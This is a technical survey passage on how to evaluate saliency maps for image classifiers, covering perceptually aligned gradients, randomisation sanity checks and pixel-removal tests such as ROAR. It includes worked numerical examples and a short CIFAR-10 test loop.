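Sparsity alone doesn't explain why the remaining bright pixels trace the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation based on which small changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel combinations, and the paper treats them as a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A slight turn of the ship in a photograph moves the image along this surface, while adding static moves it off.

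Imagine that natural images have two pixels, which are always equally bright. The only natural change is then to brighten or darken both together. Suppose one network has a gradient of (6, −3) and another has a gradient of (2, 1). Brightening both pixels by one unit raises either score by 3, so on natural images the two networks behave identically. Each gradient splits into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it:

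| Gradient | Along the surface | Off the surface | Share of squared length off the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (4.5, −4.5) | 90% |
| (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | 10% |

Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise *u*, this share equals the share of the squared change in the output that comes from the noise's off-surface part:

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

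A network that is insensitive to noise off the surface of natural images therefore has a gradient that lies almost entirely along that surface, so its gradient map looks like a plausible change to the photograph.

Adversarial training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues argue that it mainly reduces the off-surface part. A network needs some sensitivity along the surface to distinguish a ship from a truck, but it can lose off-surface sensitivity without performing worse on natural images. Ordinary training does not penalise off-surface sensitivity, which would also explain Kim and colleagues' bright corner. If every training image has the same patch, any change to the patch moves the image off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about robust training is not a rigorous proof.

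They tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of regularisation, using ℓ2 adversarial training and other methods that reduce sensitivity. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With little or no regularisation, the classifiers reacted more strongly to off-surface noise than to noise along the surface. As regularisation increased, their reaction to off-surface noise shrank, while their reaction to noise along the surface stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain point, the reaction to noise along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

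Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with a diffusion model's estimates of how an image would have to change to become more typical. The perceptual similarity between the two likewise rose to a peak at an intermediate level of robustness and then declined, so stronger adversarial training does not always give clearer maps. These results include ℓ2 training, which did not make the maps sparser in Lunk and colleagues' experiments, so a map can apparently come to resemble the object without becoming sparser.

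By this theory, even a perfect classifier's gradient would highlight whatever distinguishes the classes, which may not be the object. If water distinguishes ships from trucks in CIFAR-10, a correct gradient map would highlight the water.

### Are the clearer maps more faithful?

Similarity to plausible image changes is still a measure of how a gradient looks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the values with large gradients are more useful for classification than those with small ones. They ranked each image's colour values by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's score. They then made one dataset that kept only the top *k* percent of the values and another that kept only the bottom *k* percent, with all other values set to zero. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the accuracies:

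$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A positive result means the high-ranked values are more useful, and a random ranking gives zero on average. The procedure extends remove-and-retrain, an earlier test that also trains new networks on altered images.

Averaged over five runs, the result for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was negative whenever *k* was below 40%, meaning that a new network learned more from the values with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. For robust networks the result was positive, and it grew with the *ε* used in training. Replacing the missing values with random noise instead of zeros made no difference, nor did ranking by the gradient of the loss, but ranking by signed gradients failed for both kinds of network.

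The main weakness of this test is that it evaluates new networks rather than the original. A standard network could rely on the values with large gradients even if different values are more useful to another network. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they have to assume the new networks learn the same features as the original.

To avoid this assumption, they built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always contains the same square with lines through it. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions. The standard networks' gradient maps still marked both blocks, while the robust networks' maps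 marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to feature leakage, in which the map for one image also marks places where other images have useful features. When they always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' maps no longer marked the square. They also proved, for a simplified version of the data, that a very wide network with one hidden layer can classify perfectly even though its gradient is equally large at every position that could hold the signal.

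A small version shows how this can happen. Each example has five values, one of which is +1 or −1 and gives the label, while the others are 0. The position of the non-zero value varies. One classifier simply adds the five values. The other first reduces the size of each value by 0.35, stopping at 0, and then adds them. For the example (1, 0, 0, 0, 0):

| | Plain sum | Sum after reduction |
|---|---|---|
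| Score | 1 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Score after every value drops by 0.35 | −0.75 | 0.30 |

Both classifiers label every example correctly, but only the second remains correct under the attack. To do this, it has to ignore small changes at the empty positions, so its gradient there is zero. The first classifier's gradient is also correct, since raising any of the empty values would raise its score. It is misleading only if read as showing which value produced this prediction. In a robust network, the places where small changes matter are more likely to be the places that produced the prediction.

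Feature leakage probably can't explain all the noise on CIFAR-10. No training image in Kim and colleagues' experiment had an object under the corner patch, so other images had no useful feature at that position to leak. Yet the patch was bright in the gradient maps, unlike the square in BlockMNIST when the digit was always at the top. BlockMNIST is also a far easier task, and its results may not carry over to photographs.

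### The cost in accuracy, and a different network

In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%, so the error rate more than doubled. But it raised accuracy on adversarially altered images from 4.8% to 54.3%.

Tsipras and colleagues' constructed dataset shows why robustness can require some loss of accuracy. Shifting every weak feature by 0.08 against the label reverses the sign of their average, and the nearly perfect classifier becomes almost always wrong. They prove that, on this dataset, any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under such an attack. A classifier that relies only on the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that in some very similar settings a classifier can be both perfectly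 accurate and perfectly robust. Lunk and colleagues' results with a small *ε* also suggest that a CIFAR-10 network can gain somewhat cleaner maps with little loss of accuracy.

Even then, the clearer map belongs to a different network. With accuracies of 90.9% and 80.5%, the standard and robust networks must disagree on at least 10.4% of the test images. For those images, the robust network's map explains a different prediction from the standard network's. Bhusal and colleagues compared maps only on images that all their networks classified correctly, so their comparison excludes these cases. Two networks that agree may still rely on different pixels, as they would if one used Tsipras and colleagues' strong feature and the other used the weak ones. Someone who has yet to choose a classifier can train a robust one and examine its gradients, but explaining an existing standard network still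 requires working with its own noisy gradient.

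## Tests with randomised weights and labels

A saliency map is supposed to explain a trained network. Replacing the network's weights with random numbers erases what it learned, so the map should change too. Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Several popular methods performed poorly. Later work disputed some of these findings, but researchers proposing new methods were still running the tests in 2026.

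### How the tests work

The weight test starts with a map from the trained network. The experimenter re-initialises the layer nearest the output and computes the map again, then does the same with each earlier layer in turn until no learned weights remain. A variant re-initialises only one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained. This shows which layers the map depends on.

In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a photograph of a ship may be labelled as a frog, and trains another network with the same architecture until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The network can do this only by memorising individual images, and on test images it does no better than guessing. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a normally trained network.

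Adebayo and colleagues compared old and new maps by eye and with several measures. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by attribution, either signed or absolute, and correlates the two rankings. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares means, variances and covariance in small windows. Another measure correlates histograms of edge directions. All these measures were within 0.005 of zero for comparisons between real maps and random noise.

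A map that stays the same when the weights or labels are randomised can't show what the network learned, because it would have looked the same if the network had learned nothing. A map that changes may still be wrong, since a program that ignored the network and drew new random noise every time would pass both tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

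### What changed and what did not

The main experiments used Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), and none used CIFAR-10.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | map changes | map changes greatly |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and breaks into pieces |
| guided backpropagation | hardly any change | some change, but most of the digit stays marked |
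| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly any change | counted as a failure |
| gradient×input, integrated gradients | outline remains, signs scrambled | outline remains, signs change |

SmoothGrad maps also changed greatly in the label test. In the most striking failure, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays and a network with completely random weights.

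Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the table shows. On Inception v3, its maps and those of the two guided methods were among the most similar, as measured by SSIM, before and after the weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues still counted it as sensitive. Chaszczewicz notes the opposite disagreement for other methods, where maps from trained and randomised networks looked very similar but differed on some measures.

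Adebayo and colleagues also ran the photographs through an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Its output closely resembled some saliency maps. The methods whose maps resembled it most, guided backpropagation and its variants, were also the least sensitive to randomisation. An edge detector often outlines the object that the network names, so a viewer who expects an explanation can easily mistake the outline for one.

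Even the true gradient can pick out edges when the weights are random. For example, suppose a filter with random weights (1, −2, 0.5) slides along a row of pixels with the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, which continues at the same level on both sides, and the score is the sum of the ReLU outputs. Where the row is flat, the filter's output is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero. Only the placement centred on the last 1 gives a positive value, 1 − 2 + 2.5 = 1.5. The gradient is therefore (0, 1, −2, 0.5, 0, 0), which is nonzero only around the edge. Adebayo and colleagues derive the general result for a single 3×3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding placements give a positive output, and that pattern changes at edges. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

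### Why the outline survives multiplication by the input

Gradient×input and integrated gradients multiply a gradient by pixel values, and randomising the weights affects only the gradient. Suppose an image has four black background pixels with the value 0 and four object pixels with the value 4:

| | Background | Object |
|---|---|---|
| gradient, trained network | 3, −1, 2, −2 | 2, 1, −1, −2 |
| gradient, random network | −1, 2, −3, 1 | 1, −2, 2, −1 |
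| product, trained network | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8, 4, −4, −8 |
| product, random network | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, −8, 8, −4 |

The object stands out in both products. Their rank correlation is 0 when signs are kept and 0.78 when absolute values are used. Adebayo and colleagues found the same difference on real networks, where the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. They confirmed the cause by multiplying one image by two unrelated random vectors, which produced similar pictures.

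A short calculation gives the size of this effect for photographs. Let *u* and *v* be unrelated gradients with normally distributed values, and let *V* be the variance of log |*x*| over the colour values *x* of the image. Since log |*xu*| = log |*x*| + log |*u*|, and log |*u*| has a variance of π²/8,

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\log|xu|,\ \log|xv|\big)=\frac{V}{V+\pi^2/8}$$

If the standardised colour values of a CIFAR-10 image were also normally distributed, *V* would be π²/8 and the correlation would be 0.5. A correlation of that size between absolute gradient×input maps is therefore not evidence that the maps still reflect what the network learned.

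The result also depends on whether the attributions keep their signs. Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that integrated gradients passes the cascading test when they do. A greyscale image of absolute values discards the signs, which change more than the rest of the map when the weights are randomised.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove the leftover outline. For an MNIST image of a 3, the digit was visible in the gradient×input map of every class they showed. They therefore kept a pixel's positive attribution for a class only if it was the highest across all classes, and a negative one only if it was the lowest. With this rule, re-initialising any layer of an ImageNet network left the map almost blank.

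The number of classes affects this result. If all the attributions are random, each class is equally likely to give a pixel its highest or its lowest value. With 1,000 classes, about 2 in 1,000 values would then remain. CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes, so about 2 in 10 would remain and the map would be far from blank.

### Objections to the weight test

If the maps of a random network and a trained network should both mark the object, their similarity is not evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this happens on MNIST, where the digit is the only thing in the picture, and perhaps on ImageNet. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the experimenter uses.

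They therefore designed tasks in which the right map differs from what an untrained network would highlight. In one, each image contained an MNIST digit, to which they sometimes added a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two 64×64-pixel photographs next to each other, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy. In both tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient marked the relevant object for the trained network and produced a different map for the random network.

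Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, but their results are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. The results are also consistent with the view that these maps are copies of the image, filtered by the network, since training can teach a network to filter out the baboon. They don't show that the method is informative on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, where an outline of the one prominent object looks right in any case. Yona and Greenfeld also concede that the corrected test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

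In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) noted that guided backpropagation does poorly in the weight randomisation test, yet clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients in a removal test on ImageNet networks. Part of their explanation is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers respond strongly to a ship's hull and weakly to the sky, the hull's activations still dominate after passing through the random layers.

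Consider a unit with random weights that receives *n* strong activations and *m* weak ones, with the strong ones *K* times as large. If the strong group raises the unit's input, the probability that the weak group raises it by more is

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{n/m}\right)$$

For groups of equal size and *K* = 5, this is about 6%. A map that correctly describes the half-randomised network should therefore keep some of its old shape. When Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, LRP still marked faces and the outline of a fish, and left the lake dark.

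Randomising a single layer is a weaker test in residual networks, because their skip connections carry activations past the layer unchanged. Re-initialising one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones. The maps also barely changed, as they should if the network has barely changed.

This objection applies only to maps that stay similar after partial randomisation. The X-ray network had no trained weights left, so its unchanged guided backpropagation map still counts as a failure, unless one accepts Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the correct map would also have stayed the same.

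**The similarity measure.** In one window, let *m* and *s*² be the mean and variance of the old map, *m*′ and *s*′² those of the new one, and *q* their covariance. With two small constants *k*₁ and *k*₂,

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{k_1+2\,m\,m'}{k_1+m^2+m'^2}\times\frac{k_2+2\,q}{k_2+s^2+s'^2}$$

Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the second factor nearly zero. A noisy method therefore gets an excellent result because of its noise. The plain gradient is noisy on standard networks, so its good result may be due as much to noise as to sensitivity. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the test to check whether randomisation affects the map, but shouldn't use it to rank methods that pass.

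### Revised tests

A pass-or-fail test needs a threshold, which Adebayo and colleagues did not set. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, count a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99. They took this value from a study of how people rate image quality, where 0.99 or more means that two images look practically the same. The threshold is very lenient, since a map with an SSIM of 0.98 would count as changed and pass.

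*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) addresses the noise problem by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that no trained layer passes on its features. Averaging made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably less sensitive but hardly affected guided backpropagation, as expected from Binder's argument. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise seems to explain some, but not most, of the original difference.

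Their other revision needs no similarity measure. It sorts the attributions into bins, computes the entropy *ξ* of the resulting histogram, and measures how much it rises when all the weights become random:

$$q=\frac{\xi(\text{random})-\xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})},\qquad \xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of attributions in bin *i*. With this score, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. But a histogram doesn't record where the attributions are in the image. If randomisation moved all the bright pixels from the ship to the sky, the entropy would stay the same and *q* would be zero, although the map had changed completely. The reversed ranking therefore doesn't overturn the earlier evidence against guided backpropagation.

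Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability by checking whether their results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under major ones. The original test scored an average of 0.61 out of 1 across 16 combinations of datasets, networks and methods, compared with 0.62 for the version with noisy copies and 0.65 for the entropy version. The original was never the best of the three, but the improvements are small. The maps from every saliency method they examined changed at least slightly under randomisation, so all the methods pass the yes-or-no version.

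### Results from 2025 and 2026

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests maps from a small transformer for medical images and shows that the result can depend on the similarity measure. After complete randomisation, the network's built-in map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that it fails the test. But the rank correlation between the two maps was negative, and their brightest 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give.

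Smooth maps without negative values cause this disagreement. If two such maps are uncorrelated and have the same mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is about *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²). When the standard deviation is only 20% of the mean, the similarity is already about 0.96. Grad-CAM maps are also smooth and never negative, so cosine similarity is a poor choice for comparing them.

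Other recent papers have adopted the corrections unevenly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder's criticism but still randomises only the last three layers of VGG-16, as one diagnostic among several. After randomisation, the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Some similarity is expected because the convolutions were left intact, but a correlation this high means that the map hardly depends on the layers that turn features into classes. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also randomises layers from the output down.

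*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises all the weights at once, because its maps look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the correlation between maps from before and after randomisation was 0.28, and the overlap between the selected regions was only 0.04, which is good evidence that the method is more than an edge detector. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers from the top down, from the bottom up and individually, and reports low correlations after the first randomised layer in all three cases. The low correlations therefore don't depend on the order of randomisation, but they could still depend on noise.

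### Running the tests on CIFAR-10

For a network such as All-CNN-C, the weight test is a short loop:

```
c = the image's true class                 # the same class throughout
old = map(net, x, c)                       # signed, before any rescaling
for layer in bottom .. top:                # then repeat from top to bottom
    re-initialise weights and biases of layer
    if net has batch norm: reset it, recompute its stored averages
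    new = map(net, x, c)
    record change in the ten class scores
    record rank correlation of old and new, signed and absolute
    record SSIM of old and new
```

Averaging over a few hundred images and several random initialisations gives a stable result. Keeping the class fixed matters because a randomised network usually predicts a different class, which alone might change the map. If randomisation has barely changed the class scores, a similar map does not mean that the visualisation method has failed the test. With All-CNN-C, the scores should again come from the values before the last ReLU.

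For Grad-CAM, the comparison should use the raw grid. The rank correlation of two unrelated 6×6 grids varies by about 0.17 around zero, so the result from a single image is weak evidence.

The objections suggest two controls. One is to train a second network normally from a different random start and compare its maps with those of the original. If the rank correlation between the two sets of maps is only 0.1, a correlation of 0.05 after randomisation is hardly evidence of sensitivity. The other control is to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image and check whether the result holds.

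Data augmentation and dropout should be off for the label test because both make memorisation harder, and the network trained on correct labels needs the same settings. If the network is too small to memorise 50,000 random labels, both networks can be trained on the same smaller subset. About a tenth of the shuffled labels will be correct by chance, which is harmless. All the layers adapt to the shuffled labels, so the objection about untouched lower layers doesn't apply. However, the network still trains on real photographs and may learn edge filters similar to those of the network trained on correct labels.

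Yona and Greenfeld's test with paired photographs is easy to recreate with CIFAR-10 by placing an animal and a vehicle side by side in random order, training a network to name the animal, and comparing its maps with those of a network with random weights. All-CNN-C can process the wider images without modification because it averages over the whole grid its last layer produces, whatever the grid's size. If a method marks the vehicle as brightly as the animal once the network is accurate, the similarity between trained and random maps can't be explained by the image containing only one object.

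## Tests that remove pixels

A saliency map can pass the randomisation tests and still mark the wrong pixels. Removal tests check the marked pixels directly. If the pixels with the highest attributions matter most to the network, replacing them should quickly lower the probability of the predicted class, and replacing the pixels with the lowest attributions should hardly lower it.

### Perturbation curves

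The experimenter sorts the pixels of an image by attribution, replaces them one at a time, and runs the network after each replacement. Plotting the class probability against the number of replaced pixels gives a perturbation curve. The usual summary is the area over the curve, which Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write as

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\big)\Big\rangle$$

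Here *f* is the probability of the class the network originally predicted, *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* replacements, *L* is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over all images.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a ship a probability of 0.95 for the class "ship". Replacing the three most relevant pixels one at a time lowers the probability to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.35, so the area is (0.15 + 0.40 + 0.60)/4, or about 0.29. Replacing the three least relevant pixels lowers it to 0.94, 0.93 and 0.90, which gives an area of 0.02. A good map has a large area when the most relevant pixels are replaced first and a small one when the least relevant are replaced first.

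A deletion curve plots the class probability as pixels are removed, most relevant first, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion curve plots the same probability as pixels are restored to a blank or blurred image, again most relevant first, so a larger area is better. If the replacement values are the same, insertion produces the same images as removing the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse order.

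### Testing the tests on CIFAR-10

Tomsett and colleagues asked whether such scores are reliable enough to compare saliency methods. Their CIFAR-10 network had three blocks, each with two convolutional layers and a max-pooling layer, followed by one classification layer. It had no bias terms and classified 86% of the test images correctly. They compared the plain gradient, gradient×input, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepSHAP, along with an edge detector that does not use the network.

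In each of the 10,000 test images, up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels were replaced with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. As a reference, results were averaged over 100 random orders of replacing the pixels.

The two removal orders gave opposite rankings. With the most relevant pixels removed first, gradient×input did best when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best when the replacement was random. With the least relevant pixels removed first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP was third and gradient×input was last, whichever replacement was used.

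The success of gradient×input with the average colour is not surprising, because the method estimates the effect of setting a pixel to zero. The network's inputs were standardised, so replacing a pixel with the average colour set it to zero.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two explanations for the reversal. One is that removing the least relevant pixels first favours maps that look like edge detection. These maps give low attributions to large areas of even colour, such as sky, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that helps to identify the object. Conversely, replacing every pixel along an edge with one colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves its shape visible. Random colours destroy the shape better, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did improve with random colours when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

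The other explanation is that the "least relevant" pixels in a signed map are the most negative ones, which count as evidence against the class. Removing them should raise the probability, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the test images, so the probability could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, the signed methods did better than a random order, as expected. Sorting by absolute value would reduce this problem, as would measuring the lead of one class score over the others instead of the probability.

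To measure agreement between images, Tomsett and colleagues let each image rank the methods and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement *D*ₒ with the disagreement *D*ₑ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means that the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable.

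| Score | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

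The last row instead gives the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the change in probability when only that pixel is replaced. This correlation averaged close to zero for every method. The highest alpha, 0.48, falls to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low on most images.

Low agreement between images means that the method with the best average score over 10,000 images may not give the best map for the next one. The scores may still be meaningful, because one method may really be better for frogs and another for ships. The averages had narrow confidence intervals, so a published ranking can look firm even though the order of the methods varies from image to image.

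Another result suggests that the scores partly measure the image instead of the map. For DeepSHAP, the areas for the two removal orders had a rank correlation of 0.77 across images. A good map should have a large area in one order and a small area in the other, so the positive correlation suggests that the network loses confidence easily on some photographs whichever pixels are removed. Frogs fit this pattern, scoring better than other classes when the most relevant pixels were removed first and worse when the least relevant were removed first.

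Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and do not claim that the scores always fail. They recommend running the same checks on one's own network and data, and using several scores instead of one.

### Retraining on the altered images

A photograph with a hundred grey pixels scattered over it is unlike anything in the training set. When the probability falls, the network may have lost important information, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar image.

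Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels, their ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network could not use it.

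Their remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image's pixels, those with the highest attributions, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for other shares, such as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, with several networks for each.

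Accuracy should fall faster when a better map chooses which pixels to remove. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks per setting on each of ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order at every share of pixels removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

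Part of this difference may come from how signs are treated. Squaring a single map, without adding noise, moved each of the three basic methods from slightly worse than random to slightly better. Squaring leaves the order of the absolute values unchanged, so the gain probably comes from counting strongly negative pixels as important. A ROAR result for "integrated gradients" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the pixels were ranked with or without their signs.

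ROAR tests new networks instead of the one that the maps explain, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Shah and colleagues' later version does the same. Suppose a network recognises ships only by the water, although the hull would do just as well. A correct map marks the water, but once the water is removed, the new network learns to use the hull. Accuracy barely changes, so the correct map gets a poor result. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy would drop suddenly once all the interchangeable features are gone. But if a map correctly ranks the hull low, the test may not remove it until most of the image is gone.

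Their own demonstration on artificial data raises the same problem. Each example had 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and all 16 shared a source of noise. They ranked the 12 uninformative features as the most important, which they consider the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, removing these features quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left to remove.

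Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But a linear model fitted to such data generally gives the uninformative features non-zero weights, because it can use them to subtract the shared noise. The original model therefore depended on them, as the test without retraining showed. ROAR correctly identified the features a new model would need, which is more useful for finding out which features predict the label, but a saliency map is supposed to describe an existing network.

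### Retraining results on CIFAR-10

To test eight methods at five shares of removed pixels, with three runs each, ROAR has to train 120 networks, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. With the 3.29-second training run described earlier, training 120 networks on CIFAR-10 would take less than seven minutes, plus the time to compute maps for all 60,000 images.

Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on the small CIFAR-10 network they used to test Rectified Gradient. They also ran keep-and-retrain (KAR), which replaces the pixels that have the *lowest* attributions, so accuracy should stay high. Each point on a curve is the average accuracy of three networks. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for ROAR and the area over it for KAR, so lower is better in both columns.

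| Method | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| gradient×input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| integrated gradients | 0.5428 | 0.4185 |
| guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5519 | 0.3928 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5536 | 0.4444 |
| random order | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| plain gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

The two figures for the random order add up to 1, as expected, because keeping random pixels is the same as removing random pixels.

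The ROAR column covers a very narrow range. An area of 0.5562 corresponds roughly to an average accuracy of 56%, so the best method lowers accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points more than a random order does. Kim and colleagues give no measure of the variation between training runs. If accuracy varies by about 1 point from run to run, averaging 15 networks per method leaves an uncertainty of about 0.37 points in the difference between two methods:

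| Comparison | Gap in points | Gap divided by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified Gradient and random order | 1.77 | 4.8 |
| integrated gradients and random order | 1.34 | 3.7 |
| guided backpropagation and random order | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| Rectified Gradient and gradient×input | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| plain gradient and random order | 0.06 | 0.2 |

On this assumption, Rectified Gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients beat the random order, but the ranking of these three could easily be due to chance. The plain gradient is indistinguishable from the random order. All the maps come from a single trained network, and another network might give a different ranking.

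The gaps in the KAR column are much larger. Rectified Gradient is 10.6 points ahead of the random order and 5.5 ahead of DeepLIFT, far more than training noise could explain. But Hooker and colleagues, who used larger images, found that KAR barely distinguished the methods and that ROAR was the more informative test.

Both columns are harder to interpret because Kim and colleagues set values below a high percentile to zero in the other methods' maps, to make them as sparse as Rectified Gradient's. If they used these sparse maps for retraining, most pixels had an attribution of exactly zero. Which 30% of an image's pixels were removed would then depend mostly on how the software broke ties, which could explain why so many methods score close to random.

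Other CIFAR-10 experiments rank the methods differently. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), integrated gradients did poorly under ROAR, Rectified Gradient did about as well as guided backpropagation, and Grad-CAM was clearly better than most methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP was used to select the pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM again did well, which the paper attributes to the smoothness of its maps. The paper's own method did as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed.

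### The shape of the hole

A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In a task where the class depends on whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey. The retrained network still classifies every image correctly by using the position of the grey patch. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map appears to have failed.

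Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask that records which pixels are missing, and *x*′ the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the mask. The third is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the altered image. If the missing pixels all have one recognisable colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

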